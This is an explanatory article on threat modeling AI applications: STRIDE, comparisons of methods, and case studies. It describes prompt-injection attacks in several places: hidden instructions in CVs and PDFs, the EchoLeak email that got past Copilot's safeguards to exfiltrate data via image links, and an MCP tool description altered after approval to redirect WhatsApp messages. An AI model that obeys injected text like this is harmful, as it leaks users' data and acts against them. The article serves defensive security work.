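# Threat modeling AI systems: prompts, data, models, evaluations and operational use

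## What a threat model is and what an AI system adds to it

Threat modeling means working out what could go wrong with a system, preferably before anyone depends on it, and deciding what to do about it. A threat model is a written account of the system, its possible failures, the planned responses and whether those responses are enough. Microsoft first wrote down a method in 1999, and companies and standards bodies have produced many variants since. Most were developed for ordinary software, which follows rules that programmers write. A system built on a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, also depends on the text it receives, the data it learned from, the tests it passed and the habits of the people who use it, none of which anyone wrote as rules.

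### Four questions and a web form

Adam Shostack, a security engineer who ran threat modeling at Microsoft and now teaches it, reduced the work to four questions. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains why he chose each wording:

1. "What are we working on?" limits a team to the part it is changing now, whereas "building" would encourage it to revisit the whole product every time.
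2. "What can go wrong?" avoids arguments about what counts as a threat.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" leaves room to reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it to someone else.
4. "Did we do a good job?" covers both effectiveness and efficiency.

Shostack dislikes paraphrases of the questions. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, by Braiterman, Shostack, Marcil and colleagues, nevertheless softens the fourth to "a good enough job", which suits organizations that are just starting.

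Suppose a public library puts a form on its website where visitors can suggest books. A visitor types a name, an email address and a book title. A program on the library's server, the form handler, receives the text and writes a row into a database. A librarian reads the new rows on Fridays.

The team answers the first question by drawing a data flow diagram. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) lists four types of element in these diagrams. External entities are things outside the team's control, here the visitor and the librarian. Processes are running code, here the form handler. Data stores hold data at rest, here the database. Data flows are the arrows that join the other elements. Microsoft's diagrams typically had between 10 and 150 elements, but the library needs fewer than ten. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from W3C, the consortium that sets web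 standards, describes the diagram as often the most critical part of the model.

Many teams use STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, for the second question. The Microsoft memo *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) introduced it. A team applying it to the library's form might find the following threats.

| Threat | Meaning | On the library's form |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Passing as someone else | A visitor sends suggestions under a neighbor's name |
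| Tampering | Changing data without authority | A visitor's entry alters or deletes other rows |
| Repudiation | Being able to deny an action | A librarian deletes rows and no log shows who did it |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to the wrong people | The page reveals other visitors' email addresses |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | A script submits a million entries overnight |
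| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one was not given | A visitor obtains the librarian's rights |

For each element of the diagram, the team asks which of the six STRIDE threats apply. Shostack (2008) calls this "STRIDE per element" and recommends it for people who are not security experts, because brainstorming tends to produce uneven results.

SQL injection is one form of tampering. If the handler builds its database command by pasting the visitor's text into a line of SQL, the language databases use, a visitor can type a quotation mark followed by a command of their own, and the database may run it. A parameterized query prevents this by sending the command with an empty slot and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets that text as a command. The team records this query as its answer to the third question, along with a limit on submissions and a log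 of deletions. It may accept the risk of false names, because a book suggestion under a false name does the library little harm. For the fourth question, somebody types the quotation mark to see what happens and checks that the diagram still matches the code.

The diagram also has a dotted line between the visitor's browser and the library's server. In 2008 Shostack called such a line a trust boundary and defined it as a place whose two sides operate at different privilege levels. He now calls it just a boundary. Shostack (2026), in *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, a post from August, explains that some learners got stuck on the meaning of "trust", whereas nearly everyone already understands "boundary".

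Even the word "boundary" has more than one meaning. Shostack says people use it for a location, the policy that should hold there, and the technical system that enforces the policy. On the library's form, the location is the line between browser and server. The policy might be that a visitor can add a row but not read any. The handler's code and the permissions on its database account enforce that policy. A team can easily draw the line and forget the policy, or write a policy that nothing enforces. A boundary in the full sense is a place where data or requests pass between parts under different control and where a policy should be enforced.

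### One request through an AI application

An AI application has a longer path, and a recruiting tool shows most of it. The example is adapted from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In the article, a language model scores applicants' CVs. Here the tool can also book interviews.

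A recruiter asks an AI application to score one applicant and arrange an interview if the score is high. The application has a prompt template, which is fixed text with slots. The fixed text includes the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, such as to score every applicant from 1 to 10 against the job description. The application puts the recruiter's request into one slot. It then looks up the job description and the CV and puts them into two more slots, a step called retrieval. The context is all the text and other input the model receives for one response.

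The model generates its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The response may include a request, in an agreed format, to call a tool, in this case the calendar's booking function. Ordinary code outside the model makes the booking and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A model that calls tools over several steps to complete a task is called an agent. At the end, the recruiter sees a score of 8, a paragraph of reasons and an interview on Tuesday, and she may or may not open the CV to check the assessment.

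The CV came from outside, like the visitor's text on the library's form, but a language model has no equivalent of a parameterized query. The system prompt, the recruiter's request and the CV all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. An application can label the CV as data, and developers can train a model to give priority to the operator's instructions. Both measures make the model less likely to follow instructions in the CV, but neither creates two separate channels like a database's. So if an applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate, the model may do so. This is prompt injection, in which the model follows input as an instruction although the input's author had no authority to give one. It is indirect when the input arrives in a document, page or message,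 as it does here. It can happen even when all of the application's code works as designed.

David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent this, and compares the model to a "confused deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. The dependable boundary therefore has to be ordinary code around the model that limits what its output can cause. He cites a rule of thumb from the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An applicant can't book their own interview, so a model that has just received the applicant's CV shouldn't be able to book one either. This makes the tool less useful, since booking interviews was one of the main reasons to have it.

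### Why the same request can give different answers

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so one would expect identical answers to identical requests.

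In practice they still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation to the load on the server. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds up numbers. The order affects the result because computers round as they add. Starting from 10²⁰, adding 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can be enough to change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output may then differ too.

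The laboratory sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With arithmetic that doesn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate speed test, the fastest repeatable version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for a standard server.

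So a team that runs its own servers can remove the variation. Repeatable output can still be wrong, though, and a CV with one altered sentence is a new input that may get a different answer. For other teams, the variation mostly makes testing harder. The "New York City" branch appeared in 0.8% of runs. If runs are independent, a tester would need about 370 of them for a 95% chance of seeing such a branch at least once. That branch was harmless, but an equally rare wrong booking would be just as hard to find. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, published in February 2026, notes that behavior occurring once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product with worldwide use.

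### What the application code leaves out

Someone who reviewed only the recruiting tool's code would find the web page, the call to the model, the document lookup and the calendar function. Five other parts strongly affect how the tool behaves, but the code reveals little or nothing about them.

- The prompt flow is the path by which text from every source is collected, transformed and placed in the context, and by which the output travels on.
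- The data sources are the material the model learned from, the documents the application retrieves and any memory it keeps between sessions.
- The model is one particular version, often run by another company, and its successor may respond differently to the same prompt.
- The evaluation basis consists of the test cases, graders and pass marks on which somebody judged the tool fit for use.
- Operational use is what people do with the output, including how much of it they check and which actions they let the system take unasked.

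Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary because unwritten assumptions about who can be trusted accumulate there. Methods differ on whether data flow diagrams need new symbols for language models. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026), which offers a STRIDE-like checklist for language models, holds that ordinary diagrams can represent them without new symbols, while some other methods extend the diagrams. The recruiter belongs on the diagram in either case. W3C's draft warns that models of a system that include only technical components often miss threats that come from human error.

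### Failures without an attacker

The recruiter could trust a wrong score and turn away a good applicant even though nobody has attacked the system. Practitioners disagree about whether a threat model should cover this kind of harm.

The older usage centers on adversaries. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), written for people who write internet standards, defines a threat model as the set of capabilities an attacker is assumed to have. A participant in *definitions?* (2019), an Internet Architecture Board mailing-list thread, quoted that definition and found it close to their own. The *threat modeling* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, likewise refers to the "attack and defense sides" of a system.

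But definitions of a threat included accidents all along, even where the examples were nearly all about attackers. Kohnfelder and Garg's memo often mentions hackers, yet it defines a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that can harm the system's resources, and its examples include files that a user deletes by accident. NIST's *threat source* entry also covers human error, technical failure and natural disasters.

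Recent guidance on AI gives more attention to failures that involve no attacker. Microsoft asks teams to treat over-reliance, where people accept output without the checking its error rate calls for, as seriously as technical and security failures. Shostack's July paper also lists over-reliance, along with false output and accidentally bad training data. W3C's draft adopts "the broadest definition of threat", although only the consortium's Security Interest Group has endorsed the draft so far.

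There is a decent case for the narrow view. Once a team has written down what an attacker can do, it can ask whether a defense holds. Without a stated attacker, a threat model may grow into a list of everything that could go wrong for anyone. Shostack himself warned in 2024 about a different kind of expansion, in which taking ever larger views of a system leaves a smaller proportion of the analysis that anyone can act on.

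With language models, though, deliberate and accidental failures often follow the same path. The recruiting tool may book the wrong interview because of a hidden line in a CV or because the model misjudged a CV with nothing hidden in it. Requiring the recruiter's approval before any booking helps against both. A threat model that left out accidents would analyze that path for only one of its causes.

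The difference between accidents and attacks still matters when a team estimates how likely a failure is. If the tool misjudges 2 honest CVs in 100, that rate is a fair guide to next month's accidents, provided the applicants stay much the same. It is almost no help in predicting how often an attack will succeed, because an attacker will look for wording that works and then use it every time. Each case in the following sections is marked as an attack, a demonstration of one, or a failure without an attacker.

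## Three methods applied to one company's email and report system

Researchers have proposed quite a few threat modeling methods for AI systems but have rarely tried other people's methods on a company's own product. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, July 2026), a study from Hamburg University of Technology and the company CREATUM, applies three existing methods to one company's email and report system. The work was a paper exercise in which nobody attacked the system, and the study reports no failure in it.

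The system reads emails from a company's customers, including their PDF attachments, and writes market reports tailored to each customer. The language models run on Azure OpenAI, a service hosted by Microsoft, and other Microsoft products pass work between the steps and display the reports. The data flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 flows and 2 outside parties. The researchers say three of the ten processes use a language model, but they analyze four and leave out the other six. Of the four, one reads PDFs, one handles emails that have passed a validity check, one prepares customer records and one writes the reports.

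### How the researchers chose the methods

In June 2025 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 337 papers. They narrowed these to 137 by screening titles and abstracts, then to 8 by reading the papers in full. They wanted methods aimed at generative AI that had already been tried in a case study. By their count only two qualified, so they relaxed the case-study requirement to include a third. According to the paper's text, ADMIn is the method without a case study, but the paper's table lists a case study for ADMIn and only a proof of concept for the AI-as-a-Service method.

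Two of the three methods are only loosely aimed at generative AI. *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (Gülen, Tuna and colleagues, 2024), by Ericsson researchers, is about 6G phone networks, whose operators might one day sell AI functions to customers. Its method sorts what needs protecting into data, model, environment and process, and gives STRIDE threats and countermeasures for each group. It also includes attacks known from older kinds of machine learning, such as membership inference, in which an attacker queries a model to find out whether a particular record was in its training data.

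*ADMIn* (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024), short for "Attacks on Dataset, Model and Input", starts with a standard diagram of how developers build AI software, from collecting requirements to monitoring the finished product. (This is Vimal Kumar of the University of Waikato, not the Kumar of the company study.) A team deletes the steps it didn't use, adds any that are missing, and checks each remaining step against a list of attacks. Prompt injection is on the list, but neither of the paper's two test cases could test it because both programs took only images. One identified New Zealand's plants and animals from photographs, and the other looked for potholes.

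ThreatFinderAI is the only one of the three with its own software. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, divide the work into seven steps:

1. The user states what matters most, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
2. The user draws the system, with 72 extra symbols available for AI-related parts.
3. The tool collects the assets from the drawing.
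4. It looks them up in public threat catalogs from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and from the security organizations OWASP and MITRE.
5. The user keeps the threats that apply.
6. The tool proposes countermeasures.
7. If the user wants, it also simulates the financial losses that might remain.

Von der Assen and colleagues tested the tool on a healthcare platform in which four experts had already found 44 threats. Seven people with no security background used the tool on that platform, and four of them, including a pharmacist, found every relevant threat. They only had to recognize threats, not think of them, because the tool's catalog of 96 threats included all 44 that the experts had found.

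### One attachment, three analyses

Suppose a customer's PDF contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the model to describe the customer's competitor as insolvent. The attachment enters the PDF process through one flow. Two flows leave the process, one with a status message and the other with metadata about the attachment.

With the AI-as-a-Service method, the researchers marked both the incoming flow and the PDF process for poisoning. The method has no separate entry for poisoned data, but STRIDE's tampering category covers it. They also marked the process for disclosure of sensitive information and overload, since an oversized file could tie up the model. They did not record prompt injection. The nearest entry is evasion, which the study describes as manipulating outside inputs to change the model's behavior. The white text fits that description fairly well, and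 a more lenient reader might have credited the method, but the researchers matched a threat to a category only when the match was clear.

ADMIn lists prompt injection by name, and the researchers marked it at the PDF process. They marked poisoning and overload as before, but moved disclosure to the outgoing metadata because ADMIn led them to look for stolen data in a process's output. They left out the status message, which reveals little.

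Using ThreatFinderAI required redrawing the system in the tool's symbols and then transferring the results back to the original diagram. Some threats became less precise in the transfer. For example, a threat to "data ingestion" became a threat to every incoming flow, including the attachment. The resulting threats were prompt injection, disclosure and overload for the PDF process, poisoning for the attachment, and poisoning and disclosure for the outgoing metadata.

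A developer who read either of the last two analyses would know that a PDF can contain instructions, but none of the three would have led her to ask what the rest of the system does with a PDF that the model has misread.

### Coverage against the OWASP list

The researchers compared the results using the 2025 edition of the Top 10 for language model applications, a list of security risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance. OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August, and the last column below gives each category's new rank from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

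| 2025 rank and category | What goes wrong | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Input overrides the developer's instructions | Missed | Found | Found | 1 |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches the wrong people | Found | Found | Found | 2 |
| 3. Supply chain | A supplier's model or component has a flaw | Missed | Missed | Missed | 4 |
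| 4. Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or the model | Found | Found | Found | 5 |
| 5. Improper output handling | Other software uses the output unchecked | Missed | Missed | Missed | 10 |
| 6. Excessive agency | A bad output can set off damaging actions | Missed | Missed | Missed | 3 |
| 7. System prompt leakage | The system prompt gives away secrets | Missed | Missed | Missed | 8 |
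| 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses | The numerical index behind retrieval has a flaw | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 9 |
| 9. Misinformation | False but believable output misleads someone | Missed | Missed | Missed | 7 |
| 10. Unbounded consumption | Requests use up computing power or money | Found | Found | Found | 6 |

Together, the three methods found four of the categories and missed five. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered all four. The 2026 edition renames system prompt leakage "hidden context exposure", and according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the category now includes any hidden material in the context.

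The new edition of OWASP's list makes the gaps look worse. OWASP based earlier rankings on expert opinion, but this time it also compared the experts' ranking with thousands of recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not make the list if incident counts alone decided it. Misinformation is among the most frequent categories in the incident record, and excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. OWASP says fewer prompt injections reach public databases because teams work hard to stop them. That's plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it. The methods did well on the threat that worries practitioners most but found nothing in two categories that have since moved up the list.

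### Why the methods missed five categories

All three methods start from something worth protecting or a known kind of attack, and the analyst then works out how an attacker could reach the system. This works well for attacks through an email attachment, but less well when the harm depends on what happens after the model responds or on what a supplier did months before the email arrived.

Excessive agency is the clearest case. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it by the damage a system can do "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", and traces it to too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. Nothing has to be wrong with the email. If the model misreads a figure in a legitimate PDF and the next step overwrites a customer's record with it, an analyst looking for attacks on the input would find none. An analyst can find this risk by asking what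 is the worst thing the output could set off, and what would stop it.

The same question covers two more of the missing categories, improper output handling and misinformation. The first occurs if other software uses the misread figure without checking it, and the second if a customer reads the figure in a market report and bases a decision on it.

ThreatFinderAI's gaps may be partly due to its catalogs. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025) compared an earlier OWASP list with MITRE ATLAS, one of the catalogs the tool uses, and found no direct equivalent in ATLAS for insecure output handling, excessive agency or over-reliance. These omissions closely match three of the five gaps, but they can't be the whole explanation because the tool also has two other catalogs.

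Supply chain compromise didn't come up, although ATLAS has an entry for it. Either the lookup used another catalog or nothing on the diagram led to the entry. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues blame the omission on a lack of explicit supply-chain elements, such as third-party software libraries, in all three methods' diagrams and threat lists. The company rents its models, so it needs to ask who can change them and how it would find out. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes a method with a separate step in which defenders list what an attacker could gain through third-party components.

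The difference between system prompt leakage and the disclosure threats that all three methods found may be partly one of labels, since Shostack regards leakage as a special case of STRIDE's information disclosure. But OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* gives a specific remedy, which is to keep passwords and other credentials out of the system prompt and never rely on its secrecy for protection. Asking what a customer could do with a copy of the prompt would probably lead someone to open it and look, whereas a general warning about disclosure might not.

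Teams can also rule out a risk by assumption before they apply any method. Von der Assen and colleagues tried ThreatFinderAI on a law firm's plan to have a language model draft objection letters. Because a legal adviser would check every letter, the team treated the letters' integrity as less critical and made confidentiality the main goal. The tool then displayed only 4 of the 10 assets it had found. The developers of the pothole program dropped data interception from their list because they trusted their cloud provider. Nagaraja and Bahsi assumed that the model's output was trustworthy and left poisoned training data to be covered by the supplier's contract.

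Each of these assumptions may be sensible, but the law firm's depends on an adviser reading the two-hundredth letter as carefully as the first. Once the team has written "the adviser checks it" into the scope, no later step will test whether the adviser reads that carefully.

### What seven developers thought

Seven members of the company's development team read a report that described the methods, the threats each had identified and the coverage of the OWASP list. They then rated each method on seven dimensions with a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven. Every method got its lowest score for threats that involve human behavior.

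The developers considered prompt injection, data poisoning and information disclosure the most valuable findings. One developer wrote, about data leaking through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". They said that to adopt a method, they would want templates, a short training session and a connection to the ticketing system they already use.

ADMIn scored below the other two methods for effectiveness and for clear countermeasures. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest this is because one of its three parts covers attacks on models, and the company doesn't build any. This is a problem for ADMIn because Kumar and colleagues had argued that starting from attacks, rather than assets, would better suit organizations that use other people's AI software.

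These ratings are weak evidence, and the researchers call them initial perceptions. None of the seven had applied a method, so their scores for effort are guesses. In ThreatFinderAI's own test, where seven people did use the tool, scores on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from 45 to 85 out of 100 and averaged 62. The company's developers had also seen the coverage results when they rated the methods, so their preference for ThreatFinderAI may partly reflect those results.

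The coverage results come from a single system and depend on how the researchers interpreted each method's output to fit the OWASP categories, as the evasion example shows. The researchers also didn't compare the three methods with plain STRIDE or with the team working without a method, so the study can't show how much any of them adds. "Found" in the table means that an analyst could match a threat to a category. Someone would have to test the PDF process to learn whether it would obey an instruction in white text.

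### Whether the diagrams need new symbols

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues say that ThreatFinderAI gave the broadest support, and they credit both its software and its special symbols for AI parts such as prompts and pretrained models. This conflicts with Shostack's view that language models need no new symbols. In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) also do without new symbols, proposing a method for applications with language models that keeps the four usual elements.

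The best argument for extra symbols is that software can read them. A person who knows the system doesn't need a symbol to know that the circle labeled "PDF processing" contains a language model, but a program can't tell that from the label. With a symbol for a pretrained model, the program can look up the relevant threats.

With ordinary symbols, though, Nagaraja and Bahsi had to classify their language model as either a process or a data store, and they chose a process. As a data store, it would not have been checked for spoofing or elevation of privilege, because STRIDE per element doesn't apply those categories to stored data.

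Shostack + Friends Blog's *Diagrams and Symbols in Threat Models* discusses a student who wanted to use Amazon's cloud symbols. It recommends keeping them and adding a key that shows which standard element each one stands for, so that STRIDE per element still works. A team can do the same with symbols for prompts and models.

The company study slightly supports Shostack. ThreatFinderAI's 72 symbols added no category that ADMIn had missed, and the researchers found it fairly easy to transfer the results back to an ordinary diagram. But they tested the symbols, catalogs and software together, so they can't tell what each contributed. A fair test would give two groups the same system and threat list and vary only the diagram.

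Until someone runs that test, the threat list looks more important than the notation. Nagaraja and Bahsi added excessive agency to their analysis by copying it from OWASP's list, without a new symbol. Longer lists have a drawback, however. Dandy reports in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption* that engineers who spend an afternoon with a catalog often keep finding threats they already knew and lose interest in the work. She works for Shostack's firm, which promotes the much shorter PHANTOM-B, so she has a reason to favor shorter lists. PHANTOM-B appeared a year after the Hamburg team's search and was not part of the comparison.

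Newer methods for AI agents don't settle the question either. Shostack's PHANTOM-B paper compares several methods in a table, but it rates MAESTRO, an agent framework, only on the effort of learning and using it, and marks the other three of its five points "not evaluated". In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) add a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks on agents and train models on about 1,200 computer-generated examples to find threats in pictures of diagrams. In one test diagram, a model flagged only prompt injection before this training, and afterwards also flagged poisoned context and unsafe use of tools. The paper reports signs of overfitting, meaning that the model had partly memorized its examples, and doesn't compare ASTRIDE's coverage with any other method's.

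## Prompt flow: the Microsoft 365 Copilot email flaw and a tool description that changed

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, built a real counterpart to the invented example of a PDF with an instruction in white text. Its researchers wrote an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and other Office programs, send a company's private data to an outsider. The employee who received the email only had to keep asking Copilot questions as usual, without clicking on anything.

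Aim Labs demonstrated the flaw, which it named EchoLeak, and reported it to Microsoft in January. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the finished patch to May, and the flaw became public on June 11. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The flaw's official record, CVE-2025-32711, as reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), also lists no exploitation.

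EchoLeak, often called the first of its kind, was first only in a narrow sense. Aim Labs claims only that it was the first such chain in a widely used product to work without relying on specific user behavior or limiting what an attacker could take. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists 14 earlier reports of similar leaks, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. This list conflicts with Reddy and Gujral's (2025) *EchoLeak*, a case study built from public accounts, which describes earlier prompt injections as largely theoretical.

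### From the mailbox to the web

Suppose an employee asks Copilot how a project is going. Copilot searches the mail and files she is allowed to read and puts whatever looks relevant into the context. One of the results is the outsider's email, which reads like ordinary business correspondence. The context now holds her question, several internal documents and the outsider's instruction.

The model follows the instruction and writes an answer that includes an image whose web address contains private details from the documents. Her screen automatically requests the image from that address, which sends the details to the attacker's server. She sees an answer with what looks like a broken image. According to Aim Labs, anything in the context could leak this way, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched.

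Microsoft had put three controls on this path: a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser policy that limited which domains Copilot's page could contact. The researchers got past all three. The email crossed five boundaries, and a different assumption failed at each.

| Boundary | What crossed it | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
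| Internet to mailbox | A stranger's email, free of malware | Plain text does nothing until a person acts on it |
| Mailbox to context | The same email, retrieved for an unrelated question | Whatever the employee may read is safe to answer from, and the classifier will catch the exceptions |
| Email to internal documents, within the context | An instruction | The model will treat an email as material to report on |
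| Answer to screen | An image address containing private data | The filter recognizes every form of outside link |
| Screen to internet | An automatic request for the image | A request to an approved domain goes no further |

Nothing dependable enforced the third boundary, because the model reads the email and the documents as one sequence of tokens.

Microsoft and NIST disagree on whether the flaw crossed a boundary. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while NIST's vulnerability database lists it as 7.5. The difference comes entirely from two fields in the scoring formula. Microsoft recorded a low impact on integrity, while NIST recorded none. Microsoft also marked the scope as changed, meaning that a flaw in one component harmed something that a different authority protects, while NIST marked it as unchanged. Microsoft's reading of the scope seems better, since the flaw was in the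 assistant and the harm fell on mail and files that have their own access controls.

### The same flow drawn twice

A threat model centered on code might show the system like this, with a double bar for each boundary. Both drawings here are simplified.

```
Outside sender --||--> Mail server --> Mailbox

Mailbox -----------+
Internal files ----+--> Copilot --> Employee's screen
Question ----------+
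```

The email has already passed the only boundary by the time Copilot reads it. Copilot works on behalf of the employee who owns the mailbox, so an access check between Copilot and the mailbox always succeeds. That check is the right way to decide whether she may read the email, but it doesn't take into account who wrote it.

The second drawing makes prompt assembly a process of its own.

```
Outside sender --||--> Mail server --> Mailbox

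System prompt ---------+
Question --------------+
Internal documents ----+--> Prompt assembly --> Model
Outside emails ---||---+

Model --||--> Employee's screen --||--> Web
```

Drawing the inputs to prompt assembly means asking who controls each one, so the mailbox no longer appears as a single source. STRIDE then gives more useful answers. Tampering includes adding a sentence that competes with the system prompt. Elevation of privilege applies because a stranger who can't log in to Copilot can use the employee's right to read her files. The drawing also has an arrow from the screen to the web, which exists because the screen can load images. A review of Copilot's functions could easily miss that arrow, since no programmer wrote a function for sending company data to strangers.

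None of this required a new symbol, which supports Shostack's position on diagrams. Microsoft's engineers had already placed controls at three of the boundaries, so the second drawing might not have surprised them. Its main use is to make people ask which outgoing arrows could carry what the model has read if a stranger's instruction reaches it. No single control covers that question, and asking it would have exposed EchoLeak without anyone having to guess the wording of the email.

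The official record, by contrast, classifies the flaw as a failure to neutralize "special elements", a family that includes SQL injection. Code can search for the quotation mark in an SQL injection, but an email written as a polite business request contains nothing comparable to search for. A team that took the category literally would keep improving the classifier.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

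Willison argues that an attacker can steal data from any assistant that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Checking for these three doesn't require a diagram. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025), published on the day of the announcement, pointed out that Copilot had all three. It could read mail and files, anyone could email the employee, and her screen fetched images from the web.

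Removing any one of the three stops the theft but also limits what Copilot can do. Without access to the company's files, Copilot has little to leak, but it is also of little use. Organizations can configure it to ignore outside emails, as Aim Labs notes, but then it can't help with a customer's complaint. Reddy and Gujral are inconsistent about how well ignoring outside emails works. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if emails from unknown senders never inform answers about internal projects, yet in their table of defenses they rate a similar rule as unable to stop the final leak. They ran no experiments, so the table is a prediction. Their claim in the text is more convincing, because an email that never enters the context can't shape the answer.

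Willison usually recommends blocking the route an attacker would use to send data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting outbound network requests. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison welcomes it because ordinary code enforces the limits, rather than a model that an attacker could also fool. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker.

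It can be hard to tell which channels let data out. In May 2026 researchers found that Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent, could email its own user without asking for approval. The message never left the company, but it could contain external images, and opening it sent data to whoever hosted them. EchoLeak, disclosed nearly a year earlier, had also used images to get data out of a Microsoft assistant. That January PromptArmor, a security company, had found a different gap in Anthropic's Claude Cowork. The agent could contact only approved domains, but Anthropic's own was among them, and an attacker with an account there could receive the stolen files.

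The test also covers only data theft. OpenAI warns that a prompt injection can still affect the accuracy of an answer in Lockdown Mode. If EchoLeak's email had contained an instruction to misstate the project's budget, closing every outward channel would not have prevented the error.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, covers somewhat more. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

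- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run unsupervised. A person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes deleting a record or booking an interview, as well as sending data out. The recruiting tool reads applicants' CVs, holds confidential scores and writes to a calendar, so under this rule someone should approve each booking.

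Copilot also had all three properties, so the rule would have required supervision, but people don't usually think of displaying an answer as an action that needs approval. A team would have caught EchoLeak with the Rule of Two only if it had already noticed that displaying an answer could send a request to the web, and in that case it could have blocked the request without the rule.

The rule's fallback is also weaker than it sounds. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers for a study of coding agents and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic had a reason to welcome a low figure, because it was arguing for its own automatic check, which it says would have blocked 89% of those commands. Still, the result fits most people's experience of clicking "OK" out of habit.

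The rule has two other limits. Willison has objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data, so having only two properties doesn't make an agent safe. The rule also counts properties within a session, but an assistant with memory can carry untrusted text from one session into the next.

### A tool that changed its own description

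An email is an obvious carrier for an injected instruction. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) also mentions documents, tool results, tickets and pages. In April 2025 Invariant Labs, a security start-up, demonstrated that a tool's description, a less obvious carrier, can contain one too.

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an outside program, called a server, offer functions to a model. Each function comes with a short description of what it does and how to call it. The agent's software puts these descriptions into the model's context because the model needs them to call the functions. Users can connect servers from different makers, and the descriptions from all of them go into the same context.

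In the demonstration, a user had connected an agent to two servers. One was a legitimate server that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other, which Invariant Labs controlled, offered a trivial tool that returned a fact of the day. The user reviewed and approved that tool. On a later launch, the second server changed the tool's description to include instructions about the WhatsApp tool, and the earlier approval still applied. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the agent sent it to the attacker's number instead and included part of the user's message history.

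The attack worked even if the agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool, because the tool's description shared a context with the WhatsApp tool. The user was asked to confirm the outgoing message, but the stolen text was outside the visible part of the window.

A threat model written on the day of approval could have been accurate. It might have listed the second server as an outside party and its description as an input to prompt assembly, and noted that somebody had read the description and found it harmless. The server's owner then edited a few sentences of that description. The agent's software, the model and the WhatsApp server stayed the same, so no change on the user's side would have prompted a review. A team can expose this risk by asking who, after approval, can change text that reaches the context, and how the team would find out.

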